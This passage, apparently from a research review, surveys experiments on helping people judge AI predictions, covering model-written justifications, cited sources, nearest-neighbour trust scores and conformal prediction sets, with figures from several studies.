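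A rater who accepts every answer gets 0% in both cells with wrong answers and 100% in both cells with right ones, for a score of 0.5. A rater who never changes a verdict after reading the justification also scores 0.5, because they repeat every earlier mistake and every earlier correct verdict. To score higher, a rater must correct earlier mistakes without reversing correct verdicts.

Zhu and colleagues had 19 university students judge answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. That is a difference of four judgments out of 152 in each condition, so the safest reading is that the justifications made no difference. The students had passed a test on similar problems and had at least three minutes for each one, so many could probably work out the answer themselves. If so, a justification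 could save them effort but would do little to improve their accuracy.

AI raters showed the same contrast. When they had to reply immediately, they were right 55% of the time if they saw only the answer and 85% of the time if they also saw the justification. When they could reason first, they were right 85% of the time without the justification. A justification therefore helps raters most when they can follow an argument but lack the time or ability to construct one.

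### Do better models give more checkable reasons?

For their larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used three AI raters instead of people. The AI raters' verdicts agreed only moderately with the students' (Cohen's κ was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the results may not fully apply to human readers.

They tested seven models on two sets of maths problems and three sets of factual questions. More accurate models generally had lower balanced scores. The table compares two of the models on grade-school arithmetic. Its first four rows show how often the raters judged correctly once they saw the justification.

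| AI's answer, and the verdict on the answer alone | OLMo2-7B, a small model | DeepSeek-V3, a large one |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted | 47% | 7% |
| Wrong, rejected | 72% | 26% |
| Right, rejected | 89% | 95% |
| Right, accepted | 96% | 99% |
| Balanced score | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy of the model itself | 75% | 96% |

Raters who read DeepSeek-V3's justifications were very good at recognizing its right answers but missed most of its errors. Even so, a reader would accept fewer wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3 than from OLMo2-7B. If the raters had missed all of DeepSeek-V3's errors, about 4% of its answers would have been both wrong and accepted. For OLMo2-7B, the share is between 7% and 13%. A low balanced score is a warning about the errors that remain, but it doesn't mean the weaker model is safer to use.

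The comparison also doesn't show whether the stronger model writes more deceptive reasons. A model that is right 96% of the time gets the easy problems right, so its remaining errors may be hard to spot whatever text comes with them. One exception to the trend is Llama 4 Maverick on competition maths, where it was right on 90% of the problems and still had the highest balanced score of the seven models.

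Comparing training stages of the same model gives a closer comparison, though the wrong answers still differ between stages. Zhu and colleagues did this for two small models on four of the question sets. One stage, preference training, teaches a model to give the kind of answer that people prefer. It made raters less likely to catch errors that they had caught from the answer alone in all eight comparisons. The largest drop, from 90% to 84%, was on factual questions. Raters also became better at confirming right answers in most cases, so the balanced score fell only on the arithmetic problems. This fits the suspicion that preference training makes all reasons more convincing, including those for wrong answers.

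The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that rewrite the justification but keep the answer the same. Putting the text into numbered steps, simplifying it or making it more formal lowered the balanced score on arithmetic for all three models tested, and had small, mixed effects elsewhere. Making only the least confident responses sound unsure helped no more than making every response sound unsure, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

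Adding information worked better. For maths, a model compared the response with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out doubtful steps. This raised the balanced score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten text had a note beside any claim that was false or impossible to verify. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. In one of the factual tests, the raters recognised 29% of the errors they had at first accepted with the original justification, and 51% with the notes. The rewriting tests used no human readers, so the size of the benefit for people is unknown.

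### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested 308 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta that was right half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why the figures for wrong answers are so low.

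| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

As in the one-sided case in the exam experiment, the explanation led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, but this time the sample was large enough to make chance an unlikely cause. Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the improvement on wrong answers.

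Few participants used the sources much, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click and 20% when there were no sources. Clickers also spent about twice as long on a question. Because they chose to click, they may have been more careful to begin with. Even they usually went along with the AI's wrong answer. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Bad or invented sources could easily do harm, since some participants said the presence of links made an answer more credible.

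Contradictions in an explanation were another sign that the answer was wrong. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so noticing one should have been enough to reject the answer. Yet people accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

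### Retrieved passages or generated reasons

Someone checking an AI's claim about a document can read the whole document, a few relevant passages or an AI's explanation of why the claim is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these three kinds of help. An AI had filled in a table of facts about three articles on threatened animals, such as where each study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some entries with plausible false ones, so that 30% of the entries participants saw were wrong. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 entries using one kind of help.

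The passages were the three paragraphs that best matched the entry in a keyword search. The researchers generated the explanations by asking a language model to justify the entry, true or false. The table's percentages for right and wrong entries are calculated from the published averages.

| | Full document | Retrieved passages | Generated explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
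| Right entries accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong entries rejected | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Time per correct judgment | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in catching errors is large. People given generated explanations missed more than half of the false entries. In signal detection terms, the explanations hardly changed people's ability to tell true entries from false ones (d′ was between about 1.8 and 2.0 for all three kinds of help), but made people much more willing to accept entries, whether true or false (c fell from −0.35 with the full document to about −1.2 with the explanation).

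Whether that does harm depends on how common errors are and how serious they are. If only 5% of the entries had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, those with explanations would have been right 95% of the time and those with the full document 90%. But in every 100 entries, those with explanations would have accepted about three false ones, compared with one for those with the full document.

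Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each entry and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked it to justify the entry. People who believed they were reading an independent check had good reason to accept more entries. The model sometimes explained why a false entry was wrong instead, and the researchers left those explanations in, which should have helped people catch errors. For entries that summarised or listed several points, people with passages accepted fewer and seemed to do somewhat worse than people with the full document, though the difference in performance was not statistically clear. The three paragraphs they saw may not have contained everything needed to confirm a summary.

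People check evidence more often when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents behind buttons on the same screen as an AI's verdict on a factual claim. Of 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. When the verdict was wrong, they used it 36% of the time without a written explanation, 39% with reasons for the verdict and 32% with reasons for the AI's uncertainty. These differences could be due to chance. Easy access to the evidence may have protected people from persuasive reasons, but the experiment can't test this because every participant had that access. Explanations did replace some reading, as 83% of participants without one opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

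### Is checkable evidence an explanation or an outside signal?

A quoted passage is an explanation in the sense used so far. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that sources could count as part of an explanation and separate the two only to make their results easier to present. But a quoted passage also resembles an external trust score because its evidence comes from outside the model.

A system that retrieves a document and writes a paragraph about it gives readers both outside evidence and the model's own argument. If they then catch more errors, the document may be the reason. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding the paragraph made people worse at rejecting wrong answers. To measure the effect of the written explanation, an experiment has to show readers the same evidence with and without it.

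How the evidence is selected also matters. In the CSIRO experiment, a keyword search picked the passages, using the entry as the query. One false entry placed a Scottish study in Canada. The search could return only paragraphs from an article about Scotland, and the lack of any mention of Canada was a sign that the entry was wrong. A model that picks its own quotations, however, can leave out the passage that contradicts its claim.

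The notes that Zhu and colleagues added to factual answers are closer to a trust score, because they give a stronger model's judgment of each claim in words. A reader who knows the subject can check a note, but other readers must decide how much to trust the stronger model, and for that they need to know how often its notes are right.

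## Can agreement with similar past cases show when to trust a prediction?

People can check a prediction against similar past cases with known answers, without relying on an explanation from the model or the output of another model. If a classifier labels a skin lesion benign but the most similar lesions on file turned out to be malignant, the prediction is worth checking again. Jiang and colleagues' nearest-neighbour trust score expresses this comparison as a number.

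### How the score works

The method first removes labelled examples that are unusual for their class. It measures how far from each example it must search to find ten of the same class, then drops a chosen fraction of each class, starting with the examples that have the largest distances. These isolated examples may be oddities or labelling mistakes.

The score is then a ratio of two distances, each measured from the new case to the closest remaining example of a class:

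trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class).

Suppose the classifier predicts "benign", the nearest benign lesion is 1.5 away and the nearest malignant one is 3.0 away. The score is 3.0/1.5 = 2, which supports the prediction. If the distances were reversed, the score would be 0.5, which would be a reason to doubt the prediction. The filtering step matters because a single benign lesion mislabelled as malignant, at a distance of 0.5, would cut the score from 2 to 0.33 if it stayed in the data.

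The score has no upper limit and isn't a probability, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that the prediction is twice as likely to be right as wrong. Labelled cases are needed to find out how often predictions with a given score are right. The score also ignores how far the case is from both classes. Distances of 15 and 30 also give a score of 2, even though such a case may not resemble any on file.

### What the theorem guarantees

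Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the classifier very probably agrees with the best possible classifier when the score is high enough, and very probably disagrees when it is low enough. The best possible classifier, called Bayes-optimal, always picks the most probable class given the features. The proof assumes that a case clearly closer to the dense region of one class than to that of another is more likely to belong to the closer class. It does not establish what scores near 1 mean.

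Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where the data are ambiguous. If 60% of loan applicants with a certain record repay and 40% default, it predicts repayment for all of them and is wrong about 40%. A lender's model that makes the same prediction may get a high trust score for every one of these applicants. Because their records are identical, their scores are too, so no threshold can separate those who will default from those who will repay. The theorem doesn't cover these errors because it applies only to unreasonable predictions.

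### The 2018 tests

Jiang and colleagues first tested the score on five standard datasets with relatively few features, using a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression as classifiers. They ranked the test cases by score, then counted how many of the highest-ranked cases the classifier had got right and how many of the lowest-ranked it had got wrong. The trust score was consistently better than the classifier's own confidence at identifying both correct and incorrect predictions. When they trained a network for longer on one of the datasets, which contained handwritten digits, the network's accuracy rose and the trust score's advantage shrank.

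The score did less well on larger image datasets. On handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs of ten classes of objects, it offered little or no improvement over the network's own confidence. Jiang and colleagues called the result for photographs of 100 classes of objects "essentially a negative result".

One possible reason is mathematical. The score depends on locating the dense region of each class, and one term in the bound on the error in locating it shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/(2D)), where *n* is the number of examples and *D* the number of features. Halving this term takes 16 times as many examples with two features and about a million times as many with ten. If the data really vary in only a few ways, the number of those ways replaces *D* and the term shrinks faster.

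### Similar in what respect?

Two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel, so distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity. The internal layers of a neural network often place images with similar content closer together. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) therefore finds a new case's nearest training examples at every layer. If most of these examples have a different label from the predicted one, the prediction has little support in the training data. The resulting confidence estimates accurately identified inputs outside what the model had learned.

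However, a network's layers may contain the same mistake as its prediction. If the network mistakes a wolf for a dog, it may also place the wolf among the dogs, and the neighbours will then match the wrong prediction. In Jiang and colleagues' image tests, switching between late layers made little difference.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) gives an example of how badly internal features can do at recognising when an object detector has missed a person in an image. A nearest-neighbour method using the detector's own features had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, while the paper's method, which draws on a separate general-purpose image model, reached 0.93. The nearest-neighbour method's training could also explain the gap. It learned only from images on which the detector had worked, so it flagged unusual images, but a detector can miss a person in an ordinary one.

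The best space for measuring similarity also depends on the subject. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) examines models that predict how an intervention changes a cell's gene activity. The distance from a predicted response to the nearest measured one tracked prediction quality fairly well. Distance between the model's internal codes for the interventions did worse in all 12 configurations, and its rank correlation was 0.48 lower on average.

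### Combining neighbours with the classifier's confidence

The trust score uses the classifier's predicted class but ignores the probabilities behind it. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced NeighborAgg, which uses both. For each class, it finds several of the closest training examples and converts each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1. A small neural network takes these similarities and the classifier's probabilities, and learns from separate labelled cases how much weight to give each.

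The table shows how well three scores separated right predictions from wrong ones on three of their datasets. The values are AUROCs.

| Task and classifier | Classifier's own confidence | Nearest-neighbour trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Letters, random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Letters, neural network | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
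| Satellite data, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Satellite data, random forest | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Satellite data, neural network | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Credit card default, logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Credit card default, random forest | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Credit card default, neural network | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The original trust score beat the classifier's own confidence in only three of the nine rows, a much weaker result than in the 2018 tests. Two of the three involve logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries between classes, so comparing a case with its neighbours can reveal errors that the model cannot avoid. A random forest probably already captures more of the local pattern. No score did well on credit card default, perhaps because customers with similar records often differ in whether they pay.

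NeighborAgg beat both of the other scores in every row, though sometimes by very little. On the satellite data, it tended to give less weight to neighbours for the classes where it gave more weight to the classifier's probabilities (a correlation of −0.90). In further tests on seven datasets, versions that used only the neighbours or only the probabilities did worse than the combination.

### Newer image models

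Even with better image representations, similarity to past cases has not been enough on its own to show when to trust a prediction. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". They used a separate image model to represent 16 labelled images per class, then averaged those representations to get a typical example, or prototype, of each class. They measured how similar a new image was to the prototype of the class CLIP had predicted, and added this to CLIP's confidence.

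Across ten datasets, the average AUROC was 0.82 for CLIP's confidence, 0.77 for similarity to the prototype and 0.87 for the sum of the two. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the sum caught about 46% of the errors, compared with 30% for CLIP's confidence, so it still missed more than half. The AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.95 on types of flower but hardly changed on car models. On a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, the advantage over CLIP's confidence narrowed.

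Dong and colleagues also used the prototypes to help CLIP choose its answers, which raised its average accuracy from 64% to 76%. The AUROC of the score then fell from 0.87 to 0.84. An organisation with labelled past cases can therefore use them to improve the model as well as to score its predictions. In this experiment, doing so reduced errors by a third before any human review.

Neighbour methods also have to store past cases and search them for every new prediction. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) includes the 2018 trust score as one of its baselines. Computing the score took about twice as long as a simple confidence measure with small, fast image models, and about 3% longer with larger models.

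### A language model's track record

A chatbot's answer usually doesn't belong to one of a fixed set of classes, so there is no "nearest other class" to compare it with. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, instead look at whether the model answered similar questions correctly in the past. Their method finds the 20 most similar questions in a set where the model's answers have already been marked. A simple classifier then uses those results, the similarities and the model's stated confidence to estimate the probability that the new answer is right.

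The tests covered three sizes of GPT-4.1 and four sets of questions. Adding information from the neighbours to the model's stated confidence raised the AUROC in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but only by about 0.015 on average. The largest gain was from 0.63 to 0.67, for the full-sized model on short factual questions. A fuller version of the method did better, but it also used the variation among 20 extra answers to each question, so its improvement can't be attributed to the neighbours alone.

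The new estimates were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, which was often far too high. Most of that improvement didn't require neighbours either. Rescaling the stated confidence with one number fitted to the marked answers gave better calibration than the neighbour method in 7 of the 12 comparisons.

The gains are probably small because two questions can be alike in wording and topic but depend on unrelated facts. Whether a model can correctly state one chemist's birthplace reveals little about whether it can state another's. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) instead uses other questions connected to the same fact. It multiplies the model's rate of correct answers on the main question by the geometric mean of its rates on the related ones. A model that is right 90% of the time on the main question but 40% and 90% of the time on two related ones gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.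 This score can show that a model's knowledge is unreliable even when its answer is correct. But calculating it requires the right answer to the main question, so a reviewer can't use it to decide whether to accept an unchecked answer.

### What people do with the information

No published experiment seems to have shown people a neighbour-agreement score by itself and measured whether their decisions improved. The detection results above don't show whether they would, because the score may flag mostly errors that people would have caught anyway, people may ignore it, or they may start rejecting right answers after a few false alarms. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people already did well with the AI's own confidence, so a neighbour score would have to add something to that.

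*Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems* (van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2020) presents a confidence score designed for people to read. In its simplest form, the score is the share of similar past cases that support the advice minus the share that contradict it, so eight supporting cases out of ten give 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In interviews, operators who supervise a ship's autopilot understood this score better than two standard measures based on the model's own output. They still preferred one of the standard measures at first, because they expected any confidence estimate in their field to be complicated. In a separate survey about self-driving cars, 40 people preferred a general summary of past experience to one that also described a specific case. Neither study measured whether people made better decisions.

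*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) used a formula to simulate an analyst reviewing fraud alerts. The formula estimated confidence from similar past cases, giving closer ones more weight. On three of four datasets, this estimate mostly ranked cases better than the model's own confidence did, and on the fourth it ranked them worse. Real analysts at a Dutch bank found the system useful and easy to use, but the ranking results come from the simulation, and real analysts may not always weigh the evidence as the formula does.

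The closest experiment with real decisions is in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021). Eleven physicians and three medical students classified heartbeats from electrocardiograms with the help of an AI. One interface showed the AI's prediction and probability, with LIME highlights on the parts of the heartbeat that mattered most to the prediction. Another showed how many of the 50 most similar heartbeats belonged to each class, and let participants look at those heartbeats. Four of the 12 predictions in each set were wrong.

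| | Prediction, probability and highlights | Class counts and similar heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions | 64% | 70% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73% | 48% |

With highlights, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones, and some talked themselves out of a correct first impression. With neighbours, they agreed less often with wrong predictions and no less often with right ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right predictions from wrong ones, rose from about −0.25 to 0.57. Participants who didn't agree with a wrong prediction often wanted more information about the patient, so 48% agreement with wrong predictions doesn't mean that they got the other 52% right.

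This result is encouraging, but the study was small, with only four wrong predictions per interface. The two interfaces also used different prediction rules. The one with highlights predicted the class with the highest probability, while the neighbour interface predicted the most common class among the 50 neighbours. The neighbour counts could therefore show that the majority was narrow but, unlike a separate trust score, could never contradict the prediction.

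The experiment also can't separate the effect of the counts from the effect of seeing the heartbeats. For one heartbeat, 30 neighbours had one type of rhythm problem and 20 were normal, so the count shows that the prediction is uncertain. A physician who looks at the traces can also see that some normal heartbeats look just like abnormal ones, or that the two groups differ in a feature worth checking. But similar examples can mislead, as they did when Spitzer and colleagues showed bird experts three matching pictures of the wrong species. A count draws on more cases than most people would inspect, and its error rate can be measured in advance, but someone who sees only the count can't notice that the "similar" cases differ in a way that matters. To find out which helps, an experiment would have to show people the same predictions with the counts alone, with the examples alone and with both.

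## Do prediction sets with a coverage guarantee improve human decisions?

Unlike neighbour scores, conformal prediction sets have been tested in several experiments that measured people's decisions. Each set lists possible answers, such as "mole, melanoma". The length varies from case to case, so a long list can indicate that the model is unsure.

### Building a set from past cases

The common version, split conformal prediction, requires a trained model and a calibration set, which is a group of cases with known answers that the model did not train on. It also requires a nonconformity score, a number that is high when the model finds an answer unlikely. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer *y* for case *x*, a simple choice is

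s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x).

The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the score of the right answer for each of the *n* calibration cases.
2. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the chosen error rate.
3. For a new case, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 19 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If the cases are skin photographs and that score is 0.85, the set for a new photograph includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model rates a photograph as 62% mole, 24% melanoma and 14% other conditions, the set is "mole, melanoma". If it rates the photograph as 96% mole, the set contains only "mole".

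The guarantee comes from counting. The right answer for the new photograph also has a score, although nobody knows yet which answer it belongs to. If the new case is the same kind of case as the other 19, this score is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 20th among the 20 scores. The set contains the right answer whenever the rank is 18th or better, which happens 18 times in 20. In general, ties can only help, so

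Pr(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

This rate is called coverage. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are uncalibrated, but a poor model will produce longer sets. With only 19 calibration cases, guaranteeing an error rate below 5% would require a cutoff above the largest calibration score, so every set would have to list every possible answer.

The coverage guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint probability. A new camera or a different mix of patients can break this condition, and the stated coverage may then be wrong.

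### What the average hides

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over new cases and over all the calibration sets that someone could have drawn. Coverage from a single calibration set typically differs from 90% by six or seven percentage points if the set has 19 cases, and by less than one point if it has 1,999.

Adding more calibration cases does not fix differences in coverage between groups of patients. If coverage is 93% for 900 patients with lighter skin and 63% for 100 patients with darker skin, the sets contain the right diagnosis for 837 + 63 = 900 of the 1,000 patients. This meets the 90% guarantee, even though 37 of the 100 patients with darker skin get a set without the right diagnosis.

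Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data. Some applied papers nevertheless describe the sets as "personalized". Developers can aim for that coverage within groups they name in advance, but this takes more labelled data.

Low coverage of a group limits the accuracy of even a user who chooses perfectly from the set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who picks the right answer whenever the set contains it and never otherwise. The expert's accuracy on each class of plant or animal therefore equals the coverage of that class. Changing how the method scores answers raised the lowest of these accuracies and only slightly reduced the highest.

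### Sets against lists of fixed length

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with three tasks. Participants named everyday objects photographed from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or said what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. They had 10 or 20 answers to choose from. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set.

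The researchers first measured how often the three-item lists contained the right answer, then built conformal sets with the same target coverage. Both groups saw this rate, for example "92% probability", and could choose an answer outside the list or set. Everyone learned the right answer after each case.

The middle rows of the table show effect sizes (Cohen's *d*), the difference in average accuracy divided by the spread between participants. A value of 0.5 is a medium effect.

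| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the conformal sets | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Average length of the conformal sets | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Three-item list compared with no help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Conformal set compared with no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conformal set compared with three-item list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 83% | 67% | 91% |

Only the 0.3 could easily be due to chance. Conformal sets therefore helped more than fixed lists on all three tasks. Since coverage was about the same, the advantage must come from the sets being shorter on average or from their length showing how unsure the model was, which a list that always has three items cannot do.

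The gains were largest when the set had only one member. In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues used the same model but a less efficient procedure for building the sets, which raised the average set size from 2.5 to 2.8. People's accuracy fell from 59% to 57%, mainly because fewer sets had only one member. With sets of the same size, people did about equally well in both versions.

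The model's top answer alone was more accurate than people with conformal sets on the emotion task (67% versus 59%) and the name task. People with sets were more accurate than both the model alone and people without help only on the object task, where people without help were also more accurate than the model.

Participants chose an answer from the emotion sets 92% of the time, the same as the stated coverage, so they relied on the sets to a sensible degree. Judging from the published figures, they picked a wrong answer in about a quarter of cases or more even though the right one was in the set. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately left out the model's ranking and its confidence in each answer, so the display did not help participants choose among several answers, and they could not simply take the model's best guess.

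For the same reason, the trial does not show that a set is better than a calibrated probability. The only other help it tested was a fixed list, which did not indicate how sure the model was in a particular case. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, gave participants the AI's confidence for each answer.

In the object task, the model did poorly on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people with conformal sets tended to do worse on these classes than people without help. The coverage guarantee applied to the task as a whole, so it did not ensure the same coverage for each class.

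### Ordinary and corrupted images

The second large experiment compared conformal sets with displays that did include the model's confidence. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people to label each photograph with one of 1,000 categories. One group saw no predictions. The others saw the model's top answer with its confidence, its top ten answers with a confidence for each, or a conformal set, which listed answers in order of likelihood without numbers. Everyone could search the full list of categories.

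Each person labelled four ordinary images and 12 that the researchers had corrupted with heavy blur, snow or frost. Half of each kind were easy for the model, meaning it gave the right answer a high probability, and half were hard. The researchers also balanced images with shorter and longer prediction sets. The table gives estimated accuracy for four of the resulting groups.

| Images | Average set length | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
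|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Zhang and colleagues found that, across all ordinary images, people were less accurate with prediction sets than with the top-ranked answers. The second row of the table is a statistically uncertain exception. On hard ordinary images whose sets averaged about 51 labels, people who saw the sets were right only 52.8% of the time.

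On the easy images in the experiment, the model's top answer was always right, so longer lists only added wrong answers. On the hard corrupted images, the top answer was almost always wrong. The top ten contained the right answer for 60% of the images with shorter conformal sets and 20% of those with longer ones, while the conformal sets contained it for 90% of the images in both groups. People shown the conformal sets had more chances to recognise the right answer, and they did better than people shown the top answer or the top ten.

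People with AI help did not always do better than people without it. On the hard corrupted images, people without help were right 23.6% of the time for images with shorter prediction sets and 52.2% for those with longer sets. In the second group, showing a set of about 91 labels did not improve accuracy, and showing the top answer or the top ten lowered it. Each group had only ten images, so these differences could partly reflect the particular photographs. Over all 16 images, accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with sets.

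The formal guarantee did not apply to the corrupted images, because they were not exchangeable with the ordinary ones used for calibration. Coverage stayed high because the model spread its probability over more answers as images became harder to read, which made the sets larger. A shift that left the model confident but wrong would produce small sets that omit the right answer.

The two experiments are compatible because they compared prediction sets with different alternatives. Cresswell and colleagues compared a conformal set, whose length varied with the model's uncertainty, with a list whose length did not, and neither showed confidence figures. Zhang and colleagues compared a set without confidence figures with displays that included them.

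The length of the sets also matters. Cresswell and colleagues' sets averaged about two answers out of a possible 10 or 20, while Zhang and colleagues' averaged about 20 answers even for the ordinary images. In the pool those images came from, 56% of sets had at most one answer, but the researchers chose a mix with many longer sets to study the effect of length. Their participants therefore saw relatively few of the one-answer sets that had helped people most in Cresswell and colleagues' trial.

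Together, the results favour prediction sets when they are short, or when the model's first few answers are likely to be wrong but a longer list still contains the right one. Choosing a display for a new image is harder, because Zhang and colleagues sorted images into easy and hard using the right answers, which aren't known in advance.

### What should a person do with a set?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about 39% of participants said they looked at the set first and then judged its members, while 23% said they formed their own view and then checked it against the set. Hullman and colleagues argue that this variety reflects a gap in the theory, since nobody has defined the best way to use a set.

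A calibrated probability is clearly useful to someone who has no information the model lacks. If a photograph has a 20% probability of showing melanoma, a doctor can weigh the harm of an unnecessary biopsy against the harm of a missed cancer. The prediction set "mole, melanoma" doesn't show which diagnosis is more likely or by how much.

A 95% coverage guarantee is an average over all prediction sets, so a particular set may contain the right answer much more or less often than that. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, three answers A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a set with 95% coverage contains B and C. Someone might split the 95% between B and C according to how common each is in general, which gives 63% and 32%, and leave 5% for A. But this assumes that this particular set is right 95% of the time. To check that, a person would have to learn how often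 each possible set is right, which is impractical with 1,000 labels.

The problem is worse when the doctor knows something the model doesn't. Suppose the patient says the spot has grown quickly, and fast growth is six times as common with melanoma as with other conditions that look similar in a photograph. A doctor who starts from the model's 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, can multiply the odds by six to get 6 to 4, or 60%. A prediction set gives the doctor no odds to start from. Its coverage among patients with fast-growing spots is also unknown, because the model never had that information.

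Probabilities don't fully solve the problem. The model's 20% is too low for this patient, and a real doctor may not know that the right multiplier is six. But the probability at least has a defined role in the calculation. Hullman and colleagues argue that a coverage guarantee doesn't by itself establish that a set will help someone decide. They leave open whether sets can be useful, since people may not make ideal use of probabilities either.

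Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, define a best action for someone who knows only the set and its coverage. For each action, they take the largest loss it could cause if the right answer is inside the set (L_in) and the largest if it is outside (L_out). The worst possible average loss is then

L_in + α × max(L_out − L_in, 0),

and the best action is the one that makes this figure smallest.

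Suppose a prediction set with a 5% error rate contains only harmless conditions. A biopsy has a loss of 3 whatever the diagnosis. Reassuring the patient has a loss of 0 if the condition is harmless and 100 if it is melanoma. The worst-case expected loss is 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5 for reassurance and 3 for a biopsy, so the doctor should order a biopsy even though melanoma isn't in the set. With a 1% error rate, the figure for reassurance falls to 1, so the doctor should reassure the patient instead.

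This rule gives prediction sets a defined use, but it is pessimistic and ignores everything the doctor learns from the patient. Its derivation also assumes that the coverage holds for every kind of case, which ordinary conformal sets cannot guarantee. Wang and Dobriban still found fewer critical mistakes when they applied the rule to sets whose coverage holds only on average.

### Restricting the choice

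Another reply to the objection is to make people choose from the set, so that they never have to judge when to choose a label outside it. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this with 2,751 people who made more than 194,000 predictions about images. People were more accurate when they could pick only from the set than when they were encouraged to pick from it but could choose any label.

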